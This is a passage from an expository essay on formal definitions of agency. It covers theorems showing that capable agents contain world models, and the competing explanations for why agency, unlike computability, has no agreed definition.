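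- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent has at least two actions and never chooses at random.
- For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate p̂ with

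|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if n is 101, and at most 0.0075 if n is 10,001.

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a button works 70% of the time, and the agent must press it ten times. Its first action commits it to a goal of either at most r successes or more than r. The chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7. This switch shows that the median number of successes is 7, so the button works about 70% of the time.

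Richens and colleagues also proved that the method cannot work for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely.

This theorem has an advantage over Savage's. One can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random, but those beliefs and utilities need not match anything in the world. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds, rather than that its preferences are consistent.

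However, they acknowledge that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would meet the conditions, just as a program that plans would. "Contain" in the title therefore means that one can calculate the model from the agent's behavior.

The two world-model theorems also yield different models. If two variables change at the same moment, an agent can succeed at every goal without knowing which one causes the other, but it needs to know this to adapt to every change in its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that people in the wider field also use "world model" for different things, ranging from a predictor of an action's effects to a program that generates video.

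### Extensions and criticisms from 2026

The condition that an agent must do well at every goal is hard to meet. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that this difficulty is general. They showed that if an agent chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone, and is not perfectly optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very long one, at which it falls short of the required success rate. This happens because small failures accumulate. An agent that is 99% as likely as an optimal one to succeed at a task is only 37% as likely to succeed at all of 100 independent repetitions. The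 2025 theorem still holds for any fixed n, but considering longer goals is not enough to make the recovered model arbitrarily accurate.

Lu and colleagues instead test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 squares, they placed a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, and it took nearly the best route. When they placed a pen and paper where it had failed, it often got stuck going in circles. The test requires the true probabilities or good estimates of them, so it can't check an agent's model where neither is available. They also proved that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior counts as good. This result is similar to Shah's objection, except that it depends on the freedom to choose an agent's beliefs rather than its goals.

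*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the 2025 theorem to agents that act at random or cannot see which state they are in. For agents that act at random, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between two goals would always do at least half as well as possible, but we could learn nothing from its choices.

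The result for agents with limited sight holds even if every state looks the same to them, which Cifuentes finds counterintuitive. It holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it has completed all the required trials, perhaps without knowing that it has succeeded. It needs to know the probabilities only to make that first choice. The result depends heavily on the choice of goals. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, the agent would not need to know the underlying world, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

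How much an agent must know also depends on how many goals it has. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) examines how much information about the environment is contained in a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. Such a policy does not contain full information about the environment.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and derives what it must remember. The agent is tested by having it bet on what it will observe after certain actions. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a light will turn green with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent that remembers both histories in the same way must bet the same way after both, so it wins only half the time, averaged over the two histories. An agent that remembers the difference can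 win 90% of the time. To perform well on average, an agent must therefore remember the difference between such histories.

Simple bets do not reveal the exact probabilities, since an agent bets on green whether the chance of green is 0.7 or 0.9. If the alternative is a lottery with a 0.8 chance of winning, the agent bets on green only when the chance of green is 0.9.

Nayebi also proves something close to a convergence theorem. If two agents make almost no avoidable mistakes on the same tests, and each remembers only the distinctions that the tests require, then their memories are the same up to relabeling, much as Rogers's theorem matches the programs of any two acceptable numberings. But the tests already determine which distinctions both agents must remember, and the theorem assumes that they remember no others. Agents that succeed at different tasks may need different memories, and Nayebi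 concludes that what an agent must represent depends on its tasks.

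## What the lack of an agreed definition of agency indicates

Logicians proved their definitions of computability equivalent within about three years of Church's first proposal. The definitions of optimization and agency published between 2008 and 2024 still differ on whether a ball rolling into a bowl counts. People have proposed at least five explanations for why computability has an agreed definition and agency doesn't, and more than one could be right.

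### The comparison with Turing

People who hope for an exact definition of agency often point to other vague ideas that became exact. Luke Muehlhauser did so in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. One of his examples is causation. Philosophers argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. Muehlhauser expected questions about safe AI to pass through the same stages. Computability also fits this pattern, though it is not among his examples. He warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering, because they tend to leave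 something out when they formalize an idea.

Altair compares agency directly with computability. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes agent foundations as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet understand even their basic objects of study. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that the work is neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science. It concerns something in the real world, but he pursues it by reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need for an experiment. Computation does not depend on the material that carries it out, so people with the right definition could study it without checking their results against hardware. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation without knowing about transistors.

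He also wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation "so that we could actually build better computers". Two commenters questioned this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed his theory to solve the *Entscheidungsproblem*, and Altair replied that he was not very confident of his own version. The commenters were right, and Turing's paper used the word "computer" to mean a person who does calculations.

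The corrected history partly supports Altair's case. Turing analyzed a familiar human activity without running experiments, and researchers today are just as familiar with agents. But Turing was trying to answer a definite question and could tell when he had answered it, whereas most of the open questions on Altair's list are about what optimization and agency are.

### The work may be too young

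The simplest explanation is that few people have worked on the problem for long. Altair began in 2022. In August 2025 he wrote that he did not yet have a theory to test and would not be surprised to need a few more years. In his agenda, he roughly planned to have a substantial body of results, even if negative, after six years. If exact definitions usually take decades, we can conclude little from the lack of one for agency so far.

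However, formal work on agents is older than this suggests. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem in the 1940s, and economists and statisticians have studied ideal choosers ever since. Logicians needed less time. Hilbert and Ackermann posed their problem in 1928, and by 1948 Turing wrote that logicians agreed his machines correctly captured what "purely mechanical" means. But people had used effective procedures for thousands of years before 1928. The time taken to reach an agreed definition depends on when one starts counting, so it is poor evidence either way.

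How the field changes over time is better evidence. If it lacks an agreed definition only because it is young, researchers should keep proving links between definitions, and those links should need fewer extra assumptions over time. If researchers keep adding definitions faster than they connect them, time alone will probably not produce an agreed definition. So far they have done both, and the exact links they have proved still need extra assumptions.

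### No problem forces a choice

Another explanation is that logicians needed a definition of computability because their impossibility proofs had to cover every possible method. Researchers on agency have mostly not tried to prove anything about every possible agent, so they have not had to choose among definitions.

One question in Altair's agenda could change this. He asks whether a powerful optimizing system's effects could stay within a limited domain, as one might hope a chess program's effects stay on the board. Proving that they can't would require a definition that includes every powerful optimizer, because any system it left out might be the exception. A general guarantee of safety has the same form, since it must cover everything that systems of a given kind might do.

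Church and Gödel reached their definitions of computability while working on different questions, so a shared problem did not produce the first agreement of the 1930s. A precise problem gives people a reason to want the right definition, but it cannot make different definitions equivalent.

Different problems may also call for different definitions. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know which systems would adapt if their actions had different effects. Orseau and colleagues wanted to know when a goal explains behavior better than a mechanism does. Both questions are fairly precise, but they have opposite answers for the chess program's lookup table. One could test this explanation by trying to prove a single impossibility claim about agents under several definitions. If one proof worked for all of them, their differences would not matter for that problem. If the claim were true under some definitions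 and false under others, the word "agent" would probably have several meanings.

### Agency may be several concepts

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, advise against looking for a canonical definition. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan. They describe agents by seven capacities:

- representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available actions
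- having goals and using resources to pursue them
- estimating the value of each available action
- choosing an action on that basis
- planning and monitoring a sequence of actions
- learning from the difference between what one expected and what happened
- doing all this without outside control

Each capacity comes in degrees, so an agent has a profile instead of a single score. A sponge larva swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, but it cannot plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up also has these capacities only to a low degree. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but it has none of them.

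If "agency" covers several capacities that can occur separately, definitions that focus on different ones will disagree about any system that has only some of them. This fits the existing definitions fairly well, since MEG concerns goals, the world-model theorems concern representation, and Kenton and colleagues' test concerns something close to learning.

Chai and Railton's own account contains an objection. They call the seven capacities a "functional kind" because the capacities together let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. If the capacities usually occur together for this reason, one concept may underlie them after all. The world-model theorems also support this possibility, since they connect success at many goals with a model of the environment. Researchers could test it by measuring the capacities in many different systems. Tight clusters would suggest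 one concept, or a few, with some borderline cases, while a wide scatter would suggest that the capacities should have separate names.

Two researchers have discussed doing something similar for coherence. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* quotes their exchange. Mateusz Bagiński lists three questions that people ask under that name:

- How well can one explain a system's behavior as maximizing a single fixed utility function?
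- How well does the behavior fit a self-consistent set of goals?
- How far does the system avoid undermining itself?

The other researcher, who writes as Kaarel, proposed a monograph to separate such properties, work out which are equivalent, which tend to occur together and which are independent, and give them good names. Bagiński liked most of the plan but doubted that the separated concepts would be closely related.

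Two examples show that the properties differ. The robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function perfectly, but it has no goals in the ordinary sense. Thornley's agent with the egg and the album fits no single utility function over its possessions, yet it never undermines itself. Kaarel's project does not depend on finding a single correct notion of coherence, because proving that two properties differ is also useful.

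### Agency may depend on an observer or a purpose

We often call something an agent because treating it as one helps us. Someone playing against a chess program does best to ask what it is trying to achieve, while a programmer looking for the cause of a crash reads the program's code. Chai and Railton note that definitions of agency vary, as do the purposes people introduced them for. If what counts as an agent depends on usefulness, a definition that leaves out who is using the word and for what purpose will not match how people use it.

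Even if agency is relative to an observer, that cannot fully explain why it has no agreed definition, because people can agree on how to define something relative, as physicists do with speed. People would also have to disagree about which facts about the observer matter, such as its knowledge, computing power or aims.

We could distinguish this explanation from the previous one by choosing a single concept, such as having the goal of winning at chess, and asking two observers with different knowledge to apply it to the same program. The observers should agree if the only problem is that one word covers several concepts, but they may still disagree if agency depends on the observer.

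Whether two observers agree that a program is an agent depends on the definition they use. If they compare agents with devices, as Orseau and colleagues do, an observer whose list of devices includes the program's exact code will eventually classify it as a device, while an observer without the code may go on classifying it as an agent. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, two observers with the same causal model must agree, whatever else they know or want. Only some definitions refer to the observer's knowledge, and researchers disagree about whether a definition should.

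### Computability may be a rare exception

An anonymous commenter on Altair's post suggested that the theory of computation is "sort of a one-off" in how well it can be formalized. People remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that did not. In the same way, anyone who compares agency with computability has picked the most successful example and assumed that agency can also be formalized well, which is the point in dispute.

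Another commenter, aysja, responded by listing concepts that came from thinking through first principles, including instantaneous velocity, Einstein's account of simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few great successes can justify an approach that usually fails. The critic replied that scientists then tested those ideas against observation and threw out the ones that failed.

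Aysja's list shows that computability is not the only success. Instantaneous velocity, for example, once seemed paradoxical because nothing moves any distance in an instant, but it now has an exact definition. However, a list of successes doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. The notions near computability that converged only in part don't show the rate either, because anyone who looks for partial convergence will find it. To estimate the rate, we would have to list informal notions before checking what became of them. Aysja's point about great successes is a good reason to keep looking for a definition of agency, but it does not make one more likely to exist.

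Bagiński, who also commented on the post, thought that agency might belong with complex systems instead of computation. Researchers on complex systems can prove some neat results, but they also have to observe and simulate, and they often learn what to prove from a surprising observation. His example was Kleiber's law, by which an animal 16 times as heavy as another uses only about 8 times as much energy. Biologists observed this pattern long before Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it from the branching networks that carry supplies through the body. If agency is like this, pure thought may not be enough to find the right definition.

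### Realism about rationality

AI safety researchers had debated a similar question since September 2018, when Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, quotes his description of it as a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity for both a planet and a billiard ball. Nobody can write a simple formula for an organism's evolutionary fitness, because it depends on the organism's whole body, genes and environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness.

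Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this mattered little. Biologists have no formula for the fitness of a particular animal, yet the theory of evolution explains a great deal.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the field, argued that a general theory can be simple even if every instance is messy. No simple equation describes the coastline of Africa, but the physics of planets can still explain which shapes of continent are possible. Human brains may be messy because, like coastlines, they were shaped by many accidents. If so, their messiness is not evidence against a simple general theory of intelligence. This is a good reply to the argument from messy brains, but it doesn't show that a simple theory exists.

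Shah questioned whether such a theory would be useful. His argument had three premises:

- People find it very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels removed from it.
- Real AI systems are at least two levels removed from theories of rational agents.
- Those theories will always be imprecise.

Programmers, by contrast, can write x + y without thinking about circuits, because the sum is almost always right. That reliability lets them build one layer of software on another. Daniel Filan, who took part in the same discussion, answered that a theory can tolerate errors if we know how large they are. Computers keep working when some of their transistors fail, because their designers allowed for failures.

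The wiki page's author distinguishes two doubts. Ngo doubted that an exact theory exists, while Shah's position was closer to doubting that such a theory would help with real AI systems. The lack of an agreed definition bears only on the first doubt. Even if everyone agreed on a definition of agency, it might be too far removed from real systems to be useful.

In a 2025 comment on Altair's post, Ngo wrote that he now holds something very close to the view he had criticized, and that we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He also writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", so that evidence from economics and politics can improve research on AI. If he is right, a good definition of an agent should also work for groups of agents.

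### The level at which agency is definable

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, which is still under revision, asks how abstract a definition of agency should be. Its author compares four levels at which one can define computation:

| Level | What counts as computable |
|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Whatever some Turing machine can produce |
| Complexity | Whatever a machine can produce with limited time or memory |
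| Our universe | Whatever is feasible here, which the Cobham–Edmonds thesis identifies with polynomial time |
| A particular device | Whatever its chips or neurons actually compute |

Definitions at different levels can give different answers without contradicting each other. For example, the truth-table test for a formula with 100 letters is computable at the first level but not feasible at the third. The author suggests finding the level of a theory of agency by asking how different a universe could be with the theory still true there. A theory might, for instance, still be true if the physics were different but not if the mathematics were.

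By this test, AIXI belongs at the top, because its definition refers to programs and not to any physical law. Flint's optimizing systems belong lower, because he defines them by the states of physical systems and the disturbances they can absorb. Some disagreements between definitions may therefore be harmless. But MEG and the definition by Kenton and colleagues both use causal models and still disagree about the ball, so a difference in level cannot explain every disagreement.

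The title refers to Kant's argument against proofs of God's existence, in which he listed three concepts of God and argued that none had enough content to support a proof. The author would like to do the same for agency, either to refute the whole project or to find a possibility that everyone has missed. That would require a complete list of the possible definitions, including those nobody has proposed. Turing faced the same difficulty with "systematic method" and overcame it only by saying exactly what a method could be.

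### The conditions for convergence, applied to agency

An agreed domain was probably the most important of the five conditions that seem to have favored agreement on computability. The definitions of agency and related notions, by contrast, apply to different kinds of things, including outcomes, physical systems, causal models and preferences among lotteries.

Researchers also have not agreed on whether particular things are agents. *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* (2025) gives humans and cats as examples of agents, and adds "maybe bacteria and maybe even thermostats(???)". Such doubts make it hard to refute a definition. Ackermann's function showed that primitive recursion does not cover every calculable function, because everyone agreed that a person could calculate it. The ball in the bowl could have refuted Flint's definition in the same way, but Flint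 counts the ball as a weak optimizing system. Altair's list of examples includes the ball, an ideal gas and the entire universe, and he asks only that a theory clarify their status.

Two-way translations between definitions of agency are only partial. Translating between them requires choosing a utility function or a causal model, and the choice can change which systems count as agents. For computability, by contrast, every reasonable coding gives the same class of functions.

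Closure would mean that the natural ways of building new agents out of old ones always produce agents. Chai and Railton say that an organized group can be an agent as well as being made up of agents. Expected utility maximization, however, is not closed under majority vote. Suppose three people rank three plans:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
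| Cal | C | A | B |

Each ranking is consistent, but Ann and Cal prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cal prefer C to A. If the group decides by majority, its preferences are therefore circular, and a trader could exploit them. If it instead adds up its members' utilities, its preferences are consistent. Whether a group of rational agents counts as a rational agent thus depends on how it makes decisions. This makes it harder to find one definition of agency that works at every scale.

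The fourth condition is an analysis that bounds the informal notion, as Turing's limits on the clerk did. Chai and Railton's list of capacities is the closest thing to such an analysis for agency, but it doesn't specify how much of each capacity an agent needs, and they add others, such as memory of past events and self-reflection, for more sophisticated agents. The world-model theorems show what an agent must have to succeed at many goals, but not what every agent must have, since a poor chess player is also an agent.

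Agency clearly meets only the condition of separate routes, since economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists all came to the idea from different starting points. But this is evidence for a definition only if the definitions they reached are equivalent.

Among the notions that converged only in part, concurrent processes are the closest match to agency, because they lack the same three conditions: an agreed domain, full translations and a bounding analysis. Decades of work have not produced one agreed definition of concurrent processes, which is a reason to doubt that time alone will produce one for agency. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the three conditions come from so few cases.

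Researchers could also address the missing domain by agreeing to study systems with a fixed boundary, a fixed set of actions and a shared causal model. They could agree which of a dozen test cases are agents before anyone proposes a definition. Hilbert and Ackermann's question set similar constraints for computability by requiring one finite method that would work for every formula.

### Working without an agreed definition

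Computer scientists rely on polynomial time even though it poorly matches the ordinary meaning of "feasible". Mathematicians use several notions of randomness, each suited to different theorems. Researchers on agency can likewise pick the definition that suits their question. For example, they can use Kenton and colleagues' definition to ask whether a system would adapt, or MEG to measure how well a goal predicts the system's behavior.

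An imprecise theory can also be useful in practice. Doctors warn against overusing antibiotics because bacteria evolve resistance, and people can understand the warning without a formula for a bacterium's fitness. Cole Wyeth gave an example from AI in the comments on Altair's post. Wyeth had guessed that language models, without any extra training, would be reasonably good at predicting sequences chosen using the weights from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and reported that they apparently are. The theory led to this prediction about real systems even though its weights depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine.

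Researchers can now test definitions of agency on more AI systems. Altair wrote in 2025 that he could not usefully experiment on existing AI models because they did not show the kind of agency he wanted to understand. That position is harder to defend now. Chai and Railton point out that AI systems already pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes.

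For some practical purposes, the word "agent" may be unnecessary. The passenger in a driverless taxi specifies only the destination. The car works out the route and makes decisions too quickly to consult anyone. This independence makes it useful but also hard to supervise. To judge the risk, a regulator needs to know how well the car plans, what it has learned and when a person can intervene, but does not need to decide whether the car is an agent.

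Anyone writing a rule or a safety proof that uses the word "agent" has to specify which definition they mean. A trained policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but it can still score high on MEG. If a law restricted "agents" without defining them, the developer of such a policy could pick the definition that exempted it.
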